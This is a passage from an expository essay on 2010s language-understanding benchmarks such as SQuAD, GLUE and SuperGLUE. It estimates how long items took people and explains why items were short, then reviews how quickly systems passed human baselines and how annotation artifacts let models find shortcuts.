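For one set of inference items, the time can be estimated from pay. *What does the Failure to Reason with "Respectively" in Zero/Few-Shot Settings Tell Us about Language Models?* (2023) describes sentence pairs whose inference depends on the word "respectively". Mechanical Turk workers earned 12 cents for giving each pair one of SNLI's three labels. Their feedback indicated that they made $16 to $27 an hour, which implies 27 seconds a pair at the lower rate and 16 at the higher. (The matching numbers are a coincidence.) The researchers admitted only people who had completed more than 10,000 tasks on the platform, so these workers were probably quicker than newcomers.

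The range is wide because the workers' own estimates of their earnings ranged widely. It is still the closest thing to a timing for natural language inference, the format of four of GLUE's nine tasks.

Pay per item is almost no use for estimating time without an hourly rate. *Re-TACRED* (2021) is a relabelled version of a dataset that tests whether a system can work out how two names in a sentence are related, for example as employer and employee. Workers received 15 cents for five sentences, or 3 cents each. If they earned $9 an hour, like SQuAD's workers, each sentence took 12 seconds. But Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) report in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that the workers who provided the human baseline for ReCoRD averaged $3.60 an hour. At that rate, 3 cents would correspond to 30 seconds. The Re-TACRED paper also gives a total of about 784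 hours for all its rounds of labelling, but this looks like the combined duration of the rounds, as with Snow and colleagues' figures, rather than the total hours people worked.

For six of SuperGLUE's tasks, Declerck and colleagues list an hourly rate of $23.75 for the human baseline but no payment per item, so the time per item can't be calculated from the pay.

Estimates of time based on very low payments can also be badly wrong. Snow and colleagues paid a tenth of a cent for each inference label. To earn even $3.60 an hour, a worker would have had to label one pair of sentences every second. That is too fast to read them, so the workers must have earned less.

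### Estimating from the length of the text

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults read English silently at an average of 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. Fiction goes faster because its words are shorter. Most adults read non-fiction at somewhere between 175 and 300 words a minute. To estimate the reading time of an item, divide its number of words by the speed:

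- A film-review sentence of 14 words takes 14 ÷ 238 × 60 = 3.5 seconds.
- A pair of sentences with 25 words in total takes 6 seconds.
- A paragraph of 120 words and a question of 10 words take 33 seconds together, or between 26 and 45 seconds for most adults.

These times cover only reading. A person also has to think about the answer and click on it or highlight it. The trophy question in Davis and colleagues' test had 20 words, counting the repeated phrase and the two possible answers. Reading them takes 5 seconds, while people took 15 to 18 seconds to answer an average question.

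The estimate also omits the time people spend learning what to do. In one of Miller and colleagues' tasks, workers had to write questions about two paragraphs at four minutes each, but the estimated time on the page was 13 minutes. The other five minutes were presumably for reading the directions and the table of good and bad examples. When the researchers answered questions themselves to get a stronger human baseline, each of them first practised on 500 questions and checked the results against the answer key. At 24 seconds per question, the practice would have taken over three hours. Training hardly affects the average when a person answers thousands of items, but someone who answers only ten might spend longer on the instructions than on the questions.

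The estimate is too high in one respect, because a person looking for a date in a paragraph doesn't have to read every word. Brysbaert found no evidence that readers shift between faster and slower gears, except that scanning a text for something is different from reading it. Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *NewsQA*, tested a simple method that picks the sentence with the most words in common with the question, giving more weight to rare words. It found the sentence containing the answer for 79.4% of the questions in SQuAD's development set. A person who skims for the question's main words would therefore often find the right sentence without reading the whole paragraph.

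### When several questions share a paragraph

The reading estimate for a SQuAD question is 33 seconds, which is more than the 24 seconds that Rajpurkar and colleagues recommended for reading and answering it. The two are compatible because their workers answered about five questions on each paragraph and needed to read it only once. The time per question is then:

time = P ÷ (k × v) + Q ÷ v + h

P is the number of words in the paragraph, Q the number of words in the question, k the number of questions that share the paragraph, and v the reading speed in words per second. The last term, h, is the time spent on everything except the first reading: looking back at the text, deciding, and marking the answer.

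At 238 words a minute, a person reads about 4 words a second. Reading a 120-word paragraph once takes 30 seconds, or 6 seconds for each of its five questions, and reading a 10-word question takes another 2.5 seconds. That leaves about 15 of the 24 seconds per question for everything other than reading.

If a person gets only one question about the paragraph, all 30 seconds of reading count toward that question, and the total becomes 30 + 2.5 + 15, or about 48 seconds. If Miller and colleagues' one minute per question is nearer the truth, h is about 51 seconds, and a single question takes about 84 seconds. The calculation is crude, since it assumes that people read the paragraph properly once and remember it equally well for the first question and the fifth. But it shows that the recommended 24 seconds is the time per question for a person who has already read the paragraph when they reach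 most of the questions.

The shared time is the right figure for estimating how long a labelling job would take, but the time for a single question is fairer for comparing a person with a system such as BERT, because BERT processed the paragraph afresh for each question. The same issue arises on a smaller scale with pronouns. Davis and colleagues took their 108 literary questions from 66 texts, so their participants had often read the text already.

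### How far "seconds" is accurate

The table groups the figures by the kind of evidence behind them.

| Item | Time per item | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **Measured** | | |
| Winograd question, online | 15 s | Bender, as reported by Davis and colleagues |
| Winograd question, on paper | 14–23 s for most people who took two tests | Davis and colleagues |
| German Winograd or filler sentence, with confidence rating | 24–36 s | Petersen and Spalek |
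| Similarity of two words | under 22 s | Snow and colleagues |
| Tagging a 25-word sentence from scratch | 66 s | Marcus and colleagues |
| Correcting the tags of a 25-word sentence | 30 s | Marcus and colleagues |
| **Recommended to workers** | | |
| SQuAD question, first version | 24 s | Rajpurkar and colleagues |
| SQuAD question, 2020 replication | 60 s | Miller and colleagues |
| SQuAD 2.0 question | 60 s | *Know What You Don't Know* |
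| **Implied by pay** | | |
| Inference pair | 16–27 s | *What does the Failure to Reason with "Respectively"* |
| **Estimated from length, reading only** | | |
| Film-review sentence, 14 words | 3.5 s | Brysbaert's reading speed |
| Sentence pair, 25 words | 6 s | Brysbaert's reading speed |
| Paragraph and question, 130 words | 33 s | Brysbaert's reading speed |

Where both a total time and a reading time are available, the total is about three times the reading time. The ratio is 3 to 3.6 for the Winograd questions, 2.8 for SQuAD questions that share a paragraph, and 2.5 to 4.3 for the inference pairs, if each pair had about 25 words. This rule of thumb is based on only three cases and some guesses about length, and it fails for tagging, where the ratio is above ten. By this rule, the film-review sentence would take around 10 seconds in total, and the COPA item about the shadow on the grass,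 which has 16 words including both alternatives, would take around 12.

Items of one or two sentences therefore took a person seconds, as long as the person only had to pick a label for the whole item. Questions about a paragraph took closer to tens of seconds, and a minute or more is plausible when a person sees the paragraph for the first time. No time in the table reaches two minutes.

These times are for one person giving one answer, but many human baselines combined answers from several people. Each human answer in SQuAD 2.0 was a majority vote, which took almost five minutes of work at a minute per person. Declerck and colleagues note that the human score on RTE was also based on majority votes, with five people voting. A majority can score much higher than an individual. In the German experiment, individuals chose the intended pronoun 73% of the time, while the majority of ten people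 chose it for 87% of the sentences. When a leaderboard's human score was based on votes, the comparable time was the combined time of everyone who voted.

### Benchmarks with longer items

Some datasets used longer texts. NewsQA, which Trischler and colleagues released in 2016, has 119,633 questions about 12,744 CNN news stories. As in SQuAD, the answer is a stretch of words in the text, but the text is a whole article. At Brysbaert's speed for non-fiction, a 600-word article takes two and a half minutes to read. Each worker who supplied an answer received a full article with one question, so the reading time was not spread over several questions.

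Matching words from the question was also a less reliable way to find the right sentence in the article than in a SQuAD paragraph. The question writers had seen only the headline and a few summary points, so they couldn't borrow wording from the body of the article. Simple word matching found the right sentence for 35.4% of the questions, less than half its rate on SQuAD. The articles' greater length explains only part of the gap. When Trischler and colleagues joined neighbouring SQuAD paragraphs into texts of about 40 sentences, word matching still found the right sentence 71% of the time.

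Some questions also required a person to combine facts from different sentences. To answer "Where is Brittanee Drexel from?", a reader has to connect a sentence that mentions the mother of a 17-year-old student from Rochester, New York, with the next sentence, which gives the daughter's name. In a sample of 1,000 questions from each dataset, the researchers put 20.7% of NewsQA's questions in this category and 11.9% of SQuAD's. Another 9.5% of all NewsQA questions have no answer in the article, which a careful person can establish only by reading to the end. But about a third of the sampled NewsQA questions share their main words with the text around the answer. A person could probably answer those in well under a minute, so times for NewsQA must have varied from some tens of seconds to three minutes or so.

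**Writing an answer takes longer than marking one.** CNN and the *Daily Mail* published short summary points with their articles, and researchers used these points to train and test systems that write summaries. A person writing such a summary would need two and a half minutes to read a 600-word article, and more than another minute to type 50 words at 40 words a minute. Since they would also have to decide what to include, four minutes would be quick for the whole task.

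Translation takes longer than other tasks on text of the same length. Professional translators commonly expect to translate 2,000 to 3,000 words in a working day, including research and revision. At that rate, an eight-hour day allows four to six minutes for a 25-word sentence, about 40 to 60 times as long as it takes to read. A bilingual person could type a rough version in a minute or so, but the translations in the answer keys were supposed to be of professional quality. Translation was one of the field's most prominent tasks throughout the decade, so it is a substantial exception to the claim that people needed only seconds.

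NarrativeQA, which researchers at DeepMind released in 2017, contains questions about entire books and film scripts. At Brysbaert's speed for fiction, a 60,000-word novel takes almost four hours to read, or nearly eight minutes per question if 30 questions share the novel. However, the workers who wrote the questions and answers had read only a summary of the plot, so nobody had to read a whole book to create them. In the easier version of the task, the system received the summary too. A 650-word summary takes a person less than three minutes to read.

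Long examinations are a less clear exception. In 2011, Japan's National Institute of Informatics started the Todai Robot Project to build a program that could pass the University of Tokyo's entrance examination. Candidates first sat a national multiple-choice examination. Its written English paper had about 50 questions and lasted 80 minutes, so candidates had a little over a minute and a half per question, not much more than for a SQuAD question. The university's own papers contained much longer items. Science candidates had 150 minutes for six mathematics problems, or 25 minutes per problem, and had to write out their reasoning.

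Amazon launched the Alexa Prize, a competition for university teams, in 2016. The teams built programs that talked with people about topics such as sport and politics, and the grand challenge was to keep up a coherent and engaging conversation for 20 minutes. The winning program in 2017, from the University of Washington, averaged a little over ten minutes in the final.

A conversation differed from the other long items because what the person said next depended on the program's last reply. A program that misunderstood a remark in the third minute had to deal with the confusion in the fourth, if the person kept talking.

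## Why were the items so short?

The items were short mostly because of decisions made for other reasons. Few researchers in the 2010s set out to make them short, and none of SuperGLUE's published criteria for choosing tasks concerns how long an item should take a person. Researchers wrote that they wanted tasks that ordinary people could do, training sets they could afford, and answers that a program could grade. The limits of the models, the need for precise scores and the pressure to publish probably also kept items short, but the evidence for these is mostly indirect.

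### Easy for people, hard for machines

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed sentences like the one about the trophy and the suitcase as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a hidden partner and has to tell whether it is a person or a machine. They thought free conversation gave a program too many ways to dodge a question. Judges in the Loebner competition, a restricted version of the Turing test, had five minutes per conversation, and the programs filled much of that time with jokes and small talk. A longer conversation would have helped, but two judges could still disagree about the same transcript.

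"The Winograd Schema Challenge" is the clearest case of researchers asking for short human times on purpose. It called for questions that any adult native speaker could answer easily and that nobody needed expertise to grade. An untrained person ("your Aunt Edna, say") should be able to answer immediately, ideally without noticing that the sentence was ambiguous. The paper rejected "Frank was pleased when Bill said that he was the winner of the competition", because Frank might be pleased about either man's victory. It accepted a version in which Frank felt crushed when his longtime rival Bill revealed that he was the winner.

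If a program fails at something people do without effort, anyone can see that it lacks some basic knowledge, but success is harder to interpret. Levesque and colleagues considered captchas, the distorted digits that people can read in seconds and programs of the time mostly could not. They decided against them because a program might learn to read distorted digits and be able to do nothing else. They therefore required questions to draw on knowledge of the world, as well as being quick for people and hard for machines.

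SuperGLUE's criteria were similar. Wang and colleagues looked for tasks that were beyond the best systems but "solvable by most college-educated English speakers", and they excluded anything that required specialist knowledge, such as medical notes or scientific papers. They received about 30 proposals and tested BERT and crowdworkers on those that met their other criteria. The crowdworkers first practised on up to 30 examples with the answers available.

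Wang and colleagues then dropped the tasks that people could not learn to do well this way. One was spotting insincere questions on Quora, where the crowdworkers had an F1 of 66.7 and BERT 67.2. Another was rating how much empathy and distress people expressed after reading a news story. They also dropped tasks that were too easy for BERT. On PAWS, whose sentence pairs use much the same words in a different order, BERT had an accuracy of 91.9% and the crowdworkers 84%.

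The remaining tasks were ones a person could learn from a few dozen examples, probably in less than half an hour. This excluded most professional work, but not long tasks. Most college-educated people can plan a wedding or compare ten insurance policies, and either can take days. The preference for tasks that needed no expertise therefore explains why the items were simple, but not why they took only seconds.

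### The price of a training set

The items were short in large part because of cost. Systems of this period learned each task from labelled examples, and neural networks needed a great many. Rajpurkar and colleagues built SQuAD partly because they considered the earlier hand-made reading tests too small for such models.

Suppose a research group needs 100,000 answers and pays SQuAD's rate of $9 an hour. At the recommended 24 seconds per answer, the cost is

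100,000 × 24 ÷ 3,600 × $9 = $6,000

If each answer takes an hour, the cost is

100,000 × 1 × $9 = $900,000

The second figure is probably too low, because many hour-long tasks require someone with training. At $50 an hour, the total would be $5 million.

SQuAD cost more than $6,000, since workers had to write the questions too. They were supposed to spend four minutes on each of 23,215 paragraphs, which comes to about 1,550 hours, or $13,900. Collecting two extra answers to each question in the development and test sets, roughly a fifth of all questions, would add about $2,600. If workers kept to the recommended pace, the labour therefore cost about $16,500 before platform fees, which a university group could afford.

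Even questions that people can answer quickly can take a long time to write. Levesque and colleagues estimated that composing about 100 Winograd schemas took one or two weeks. At that rate, 100,000 schemas would take one person 20 to 40 years. This was not a problem for them because they planned a small test and did not intend to supply training examples.

Texts could be longer when labels cost nothing, because the main expense was human labour rather than the amount of text. One dataset's makers automatically produced 1.4 million items about whole CNN and *Daily Mail* articles by blanking out names in the summary points that came with each article. Rajpurkar and colleagues still wanted human-written questions, partly because another group had found that the automatic ones required less reasoning than people had assumed.

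Cost matters much less for a test without training data. A hundred hour-long tasks would have cost $900 at SQuAD's rate. But a system that learned from labelled examples needed training items of the same kind as the test items, and SuperGLUE accepted only tasks with existing public training data. By 2019, some of those training sets were tiny. COPA has 1,000 items in total and CommitmentBank has 557. At SQuAD's rate, 1,000 hour-long items would have cost $9,000, which is less than SQuAD cost. Cost is therefore a good explanation for the short items in the large datasets of 2015 and 2016, but a weaker one for those in SuperGLUE.

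### What the models could read

Many systems of the mid-2010s turned a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a vector, and based their answer on it. The SentEval benchmark was built to test such vectors. The list is as long for a five-word sentence as for a five-page report, so a longer text has to lose more detail. The crudest method was to average the vectors of the individual words, which gives "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" the same vector. When Wang and colleagues tried this method on SuperGLUE, it scored 44.3, below the 47.1 that a program would get by always giving the most common answer.

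Recurrent networks did better because they took word order into account. They read a text one word at a time and updated a fixed-length vector after each word, but later words tended to overwrite what the vector had stored about earlier ones. Long texts also made training harder. For the network to learn that an early word mattered, a correction had to pass back through every later step, and it could shrink each time. If 90% of it survived each step, 12% would be left after 20 words and less than a billionth after 200. Researchers had designs that slowed this loss considerably, but connecting facts hundreds of words apart remained difficult.

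BERT belonged to a newer family, the transformers, which compare every part of a text directly with every other part. It could take in at most 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word was usually one token, but BERT split "unidirectional" into five (Church and Liberman, 2021, *The Future of Computational Linguistics*). The limit was therefore something under 400 words of ordinary English, including the question. A SQuAD paragraph fitted easily, but researchers had to cut a 600-word news article into overlapping sections that the model read separately.

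Raising the limit took much more computation. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research, note that the computing needs of recurrent networks grew in proportion to the length of the text, while those of transformers grew with its square. A transformer has about 262,000 pairs of tokens to compare in a 512-token text, and about 26 million in a text ten times as long.

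The dates only partly support the idea that items were short because models could not read long ones. SNLI, SQuAD and GLUE all appeared before BERT, so BERT's limit on input length cannot have shaped them. Wang and colleagues did consider models when they chose tasks for SuperGLUE, but their concern was that teams would spend their effort on model components built for a single task. They therefore preferred simple formats and turned down QuAC, a dataset of conversations. They also allowed whole paragraphs, which GLUE had not. Item length seems to have grown here as models improved, though they explained the change as a wish for more varied formats.

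A limit on how much text a model could read also didn't rule out problems that take people a long time. The University of Tokyo's mathematics problems took candidates about 25 minutes each, and a problem of that kind can be stated in a few lines. BERT could have read one, but it couldn't work through it in writing, since it processed the input once and then gave a label or marked a span.

### Answers that a program could grade

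A leaderboard has to score every submission, and SuperGLUE required each task to have an automatic metric that agreed well with human judgement. Wang and colleagues wrote that some text-generation tasks did not meet this requirement. The usual metrics for such tasks were BLEU, for translations, and ROUGE, for summaries. Both measure how many words and short phrases a system's text shares with a text written by a person.

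Scoring a summary by the words it shares with a human one can rank a wrong summary above a right one. Suppose the human summary is "The company dismissed its chief executive". "The firm fired its boss" has the same meaning but shares only two of its five words with the human version. "The company dismissed its chief accountant" shares five of its six words but is wrong about who lost the job. Labels and spans mostly avoid this problem. Rajpurkar and colleagues mention easier grading as an important benefit of having systems mark spans instead of writing answers.

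People could have graded longer answers, but it would have taken many hours. If a test had 500 answers and each took five minutes to grade, one submission would take about 42 hours. SuperGLUE allowed each team six submissions a month, so grading a single team's work could have taken 250 hours a month.

Researchers had proposed longer tests. Levesque and colleagues mention one by Paul Cohen, in which a system would have to write a five-page report on any topic. They objected that it had no definite standard for success and seemed to depend on human judgement. This is good evidence that difficulty in grading could count against a long task, but it did not always rule a task out. Translation researchers used BLEU to score translations throughout the decade, despite its faults, because they cared about translation and no better measure was as cheap.

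An answer key also requires people to agree on the answers. SuperGLUE's version of CommitmentBank includes only examples with annotator agreement above 80%. The right answer could be unclear even for a pair of short sentences. In the RTE challenges, one text entailed another if a typical reader would infer that the second was most likely true. Levesque and colleagues imagined a report that the police had recovered Edvard Munch's painting "The Scream", followed by the statement that the painting was worth more than $1,000. Almost anyone would say that the statement is true, but it doesn't strictly follow from the report.

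Longer tasks usually involve more decisions of this sort. If two people agree on each decision 95% of the time, and the decisions are independent, they will agree on all of 20 decisions only 36% of the time. This suggests that people will disagree more about long tasks, but it is an inference, and length is not the only factor. The German experiment with Winograd sentences found plenty of disagreement about very short items, and two mathematicians can work on a problem for an afternoon using different methods and get the same number.

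### How many items a precise score needs

Levesque and colleagues thought 50 questions would be enough to rule out guessing and would take a person about 25 minutes. With two choices per question, a program that guesses gets 25 right on average and reaches 35 only about once in 300 attempts. But the systems at the top of a leaderboard all did much better than guessing, and their scores often differed by a point or less.

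The typical chance error in an accuracy score, its standard error, is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share of items that the system gets right in the long run and n is the number of items. Suppose researchers can pay for T hours of human work on the answer key and each item takes t hours. They can then afford n = T ÷ t items, and

SE = √(p × (1 − p) × t ÷ T)

In 100 hours, a benchmark's builders could collect answers to 15,000 items at 24 seconds each, or to 100 items at an hour each. For a system with an accuracy of 80%, the standard error would be 0.3 percentage points on the short items and 4 points on the long ones. Each long item takes 150 times as long, so with the same total time the error is √150, or about 12, times as large.

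Distinguishing an accuracy of 90% from one of 91% with reasonable confidence takes around 7,000 items if each system gets its own random sample. Fewer are usually enough if both systems answer the same items, as on a leaderboard. A person would need about 47 hours to answer 7,000 items at 24 seconds each, and three and a half years of full-time work at an hour each. Treating the steps of a long task as separate items doesn't solve the problem, because one early mistake can spoil many later steps.

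This is a strong argument for short items, but there is little sign that it guided anyone's decisions about length. GLUE gave WNLI, which had 146 test items, the same weight as tasks that had thousands. Organisers who cared a great deal about precision would be unlikely to do that. The large number of items was more likely a welcome result of the search for training data.

### Competition and careers

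Researchers were breaking language into small, scorable tasks before any of these datasets existed. In 1969, John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. According to Koch and Peterson, his criticism largely ended American funding for computational work on language until the mid-1980s, apart from one programme in the early 1970s.

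In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA with a small budget, proposed a way to see at once what the agency was getting for its money. Every team would work on the same task, and DARPA would score their programs on data that the teams had not seen. The winner would get the grant, but everyone would have to share their methods. This became known as the common task framework, or common task method. Charles Wayne, another DARPA manager, organised the first competition in 1987. A statistical speech recogniser from BBN Technologies narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical system beat the rule-based one decisively.

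In *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, Church (2017) argues that no programme without this emphasis on evaluation could have found funding in America at the time. The agency chose the problems and, from the start, deliberately divided them into tasks small enough to be achievable and measurable. Mark Liberman, a former head of linguistics at Bell Labs, told Koch and Peterson that a colleague who disliked formal evaluation had compared it to "being in first grade again".

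Benchmarks became more useful as the field grew. By the early 2000s the field had too many people for researchers to keep track of progress through personal contacts, and some of the researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed saw benchmarks as the replacement. Researchers could easily compare a stranger's score on a shared test set with their own.

Scores also came to matter for careers. Koch and Peterson report that the major machine learning conferences gradually came to require state-of-the-art benchmark results instead of theoretical novelty, though such results did not guarantee acceptance. Researchers' safest choice was then to get a top score with as little investment as possible, usually by making a small change to the best existing system. Church and Liberman, who had worked in the field for decades, complain that its literature "is turning into a giant leaderboard". In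 *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho says evaluation could be much better if researchers did not "lazily maximize the number of publications".

This would probably favour short items, because someone who wants to try 20 variants of a system before a conference deadline needs each score quickly. A program can grade thousands of labels in seconds, while people might need weeks to grade 20 sets of long reports. But the link to item length is an inference, because Koch and Peterson did not study the length of test items. Their interviews and publication counts concern the rise of neural networks at the expense of other methods.

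Competition does not require short tasks either. In 2005, DARPA offered $2 million for a driverless car that could finish a 132-mile desert course, and the winning car took almost seven hours. The race had a common task, a public ranking and a clear result, but it had to be held in a desert, and teams could not rerun it every night.

### What researchers got in return

The choices that kept items short also made results comparable, which sometimes settled long-running arguments. DARPA's speech competitions used a crude score based on how many words a program got right, regardless of how much each word mattered to the meaning. Yet the results showed that statistical systems handled real speech better than rule-based ones, which many linguists had doubted.

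GLUE's simple formats also made it easier to see how much pretraining helped. Researchers could fine-tune one pretrained model on each task and see whether scores improved across tasks. The strongest baseline that learned each task separately, with no pretraining beyond the level of single words, scored 63.7. GPT, a pretrained model that OpenAI released in 2018, scored 72.8, and BERT scored 80.2. If every task had needed its own complex system, it would have been much harder to tell whether the gains came from pretraining or from the rest of the system.

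Wang and colleagues point out that the developers of both models used GLUE to test and demonstrate their work. Its range of dataset sizes also made it useful for this. RTE has only about 2,500 training examples, too few for a model to learn much about English from scratch, and it was among the tasks where models gained most from what they had learned elsewhere.

Clear results could also change minds. Andrew Gordon Wilson, another contributor to *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, recalls that many researchers looked down on neural networks until they saw striking results on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark that everyone understood. He suspects that acceptance would otherwise have taken many more years. Hardt, similarly impressed, writes of benchmarks that "they shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". A basic rule of statistics is to keep test data locked away,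 but researchers put it on the internet and competed on it for years.

Koch and Peterson found that publications on neural networks rose sharply after 2012, while work on other methods stagnated. Some of those methods had advantages that accuracy scores do not measure, such as making decisions that people could follow. Earlier papers had often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which favored systems that learned from little data. Tables of final scores largely replaced those plots.

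The best defence of short items may be that longer ones would have been useless at the time. Levesque and colleagues wanted a test on which researchers could make gradual progress, starting with questions for ten-year-olds and moving up to university level. When GLUE came out, systems did little better than guessing on RTE, a task with only two possible answers. On a job that takes a person a day, every system of 2018 would almost certainly have scored zero, so researchers could not have used the results to tell which method was better.

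## How quickly did systems pass the human scores, and what did that show?

Systems passed the published human scores on SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE within about two years of each benchmark's release. Much of their improvement carried over to new questions. But most of the human scores came from lightly trained crowdworkers, and systems could get many items right without the reasoning the items were meant to test.

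### The dates

| Benchmark | Early system score | Human score | A system passed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, first version | 67.8 (August 2016) | 91.2 | September 2018 | 25 months |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 66.3 (May 2018) | about 89.5 | March 2019 | 10 months |
| GLUE | 70.0 (2018) | 87.1 | by early July 2019 | a little over a year |
| SuperGLUE | 71.5 (May 2019) | 89.8 | by January 2021 | about 20 months |

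By 2020, the best systems had reached F1 scores of 95.4 on the first version of SQuAD and 93.0 on the second, according to Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report*, a yearly survey of AI.

On May 24, 2019, the leading system on GLUE was BigBird, a variant of BERT, with a score of 83.9. Nangia and Bowman had just measured the human score and warned that systems had little room left to improve. About six weeks later, the top score was 88.4.

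Wang and colleagues built SuperGLUE because systems had little room left to improve on GLUE. Their best baseline scored almost 20 points below people, and they expected the gaps to be hard to close. Microsoft's DeBERTa model passed the human average in less than two years, with a score of 90.3. Stanford HAI pointed out that a higher average did not mean that the model beat people on every task.

Progress on a single task could be sudden. For about a year, no system on the GLUE leaderboard beat 65.1% on WNLI, a task based on Winograd schemas. That was the score for always giving the most common label, and many teams submitted that label for every item. BERT's developers left the task out as "problematic", and several other papers suggested that it was somehow broken. But Nangia and Bowman's crowdworkers got 95.9% of the items right.

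Then, within a few months in 2019, researchers found a way to generate extra training sentences automatically, and the best accuracy on WNLI rose to 90.4%. WNLI makes up a ninth of the GLUE score, so the gain added 2.8 points. The system that scored 88.4 probably had this WNLI result. If so, it would have scored about 85.6 without the gain, below the human score.

### How people got their scores

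For the GLUE human baseline, Nangia and Bowman hired crowdworkers at an average of $17 an hour. A button revealed the correct answers to the 20 practice examples for each task. Workers who got fewer than 65% of the practice examples right could not continue, although the platform couldn't fully prevent people from changing their answers after seeing the key. The researchers then picked 500 test items at random for each task, or 145 for WNLI. Five workers labelled each item, and the majority label counted as the human answer. (For the task with numerical similarity ratings, they used the average.)

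People scored higher than both BERT and BigBird on six of the nine tasks. They scored lower on QNLI and the two paraphrase tasks, and did worst on the Quora question pairs, with an F1 of 59.5 to BERT's 72.1. The unclear labels on those pairs probably lowered the workers' score more than BERT's, because the workers had 20 examples and BERT had 364,000.

To see how much those examples mattered, Nangia and Bowman trained BERT again on smaller samples. With 1,000 Quora pairs, its F1 was 55.8, below the workers' score. With 5,000, it was 61.0, slightly above. Much of BERT's advantage therefore came from learning how pairs were labeled "same" or "different" in this dataset, which does not necessarily mean it understood the questions better.

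They also looked only at items on which all five workers had agreed. BERT's F1 lead over people on the Quora pairs shrank from 12.6 points to 3.9, and people moved ahead on MRPC, the other paraphrase task. This comparison favours people, because five workers are more likely to agree on items that people find easy. Still, the result fits the idea that unclear labels had lowered people's scores.

Higher human scores on the two paraphrase tasks alone could have delayed the date on which systems passed people. If the crowdworkers had matched BigBird on those tasks, their GLUE score would have been 89.0, higher than the 88.4 a system reached in July 2019. Better-trained people could also do better on CoLA, the task of judging whether a sentence is acceptable. Five linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 on it, compared with 66.4 for the crowdworkers and 65.4 for BigBird.

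SQuAD had at least three human scores. Rajpurkar and colleagues' paper gave an F1 of 86.8, and systems were already close to that in mid-2017, when the best of them had 84.7. The human score that systems passed in 2018 was 91.2. Miller and colleagues, who answered questions themselves after 500 practice questions, averaged 95.1 on the development set. XLNet, the best system they tested, only matched that average, with 95.1 on SQuAD.

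### Unequal conditions on SuperGLUE

Declerck and colleagues examined SuperGLUE's human scores and found that systems had answered the full test sets, while people had usually answered only some of the items. People answered 300 of the 1,400 items in WiC, 500 of the 3,000 in RTE, and 100 of the 3,245 yes-or-no questions in BoolQ.

Testing people on a random sample of items makes their score less precise, though it is not unfair in itself. With 100 items, a human accuracy of 89% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Averaging over eight tasks reduces the error, probably to between half a point and a point. DeBERTa's lead over people was half a point, so that result alone could not show that it was better than the people tested, even if we accept SuperGLUE's way of scoring.

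Most tasks scored people by majority vote, but WiC averaged their individual scores, which usually gives a lower result. Even so, WiC was one of the tasks on which people still led in 2023, with 80.0% against 77.7% for the best of the top five systems.

Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay might partly explain why people did so much worse than systems on ReCoRD, where workers earned $3.60 an hour, compared with $23.75 for six other tasks. That is plausible, but the best-paid workers also scored below systems on some tasks. On BoolQ, they scored 89.0%, while the best of the top five systems scored 92.4%. On COPA, for the same pay, people scored 100%.

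Some of the official answers were wrong. In one MultiRC item about what changes the motion of an object, the official answer was true for "Mass of the object" and false for "The object's mass". In a BoolQ item, shower gel was a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo according to the passage, but the official answer was that it was bad to wash your hair with it. A careful person loses a point on each of these items, but a system can sometimes gain one if the training set contains the same kind of mistake.

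Declerck and colleagues looked for such errors in tasks where human scores were suspiciously low, so their examples do not show how common the errors were across SuperGLUE. They conclude that the existing comparisons could neither establish superhuman performance nor rule it out.

In 2023 the human baseline ranked 8th on SuperGLUE, 23rd on GLUE and 30th on SQuAD 2.0. ChatGPT could write letters and computer programs as well as answer questions, but when researchers tested it without fine-tuning, it did worse than the specialised systems, scoring 64.6 on WiC and 86.8 on BoolQ. A high rank depended partly on training for the particular test, and was a poor guide to how many different things a system could do.

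### Answers from half the question

A system should need both sentences to decide whether one follows from the other. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested this by training a simple program on only the second sentence of each pair, the hypothesis. The program's only input was the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each hypothesis.

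It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two halves of MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

The clues came from how crowdworkers wrote the sentences. Workers could easily contradict a caption by adding "nobody" or "no", or by writing that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any other activity. They could easily write something true by replacing "dog" with "animal" and "beach" with "outdoors". When they had to write something that might be true, they often added a reason or a purpose, which made these sentences longer. Researchers call such accidental clues annotation artifacts. The instructions may have encouraged some of them, since the example of a true caption was "There are animals outdoors."

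Gururangan and colleagues then tested three strong systems that were given both sentences. They divided the test items into "easy" ones, which the hypothesis-only program had got right, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. On SNLI, the best of the three scored 93.4% on the easy items, 72.7% on the hard ones and 86.5% overall. On the first half of MultiNLI, it scored 87.6% on the easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones.

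The drop suggests that the systems relied heavily on the clues. But a system that used only the clues should have done very badly on the hard items, because those were the ones where the clues had failed. A score of 72.7% on them is good evidence that the system also used the first sentence. Some of the hard items may have been harder for people too, so missing clues probably don't explain the whole drop.

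Artifacts also appear when language models write the hypotheses. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a version of BERT that had learned from SNLI's hypotheses alone scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on items written by GPT-4. The GPT-4 items were easier to guess, apparently because GPT-4 used many of the same tricks as the crowdworkers.

### When word matching fails

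*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) studied a shortcut that uses both sentences but ignores their structure. The shortcut is to answer "entailment" if every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. For the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", this gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" but the wrong answer when it is "The actor was paid by the judge".

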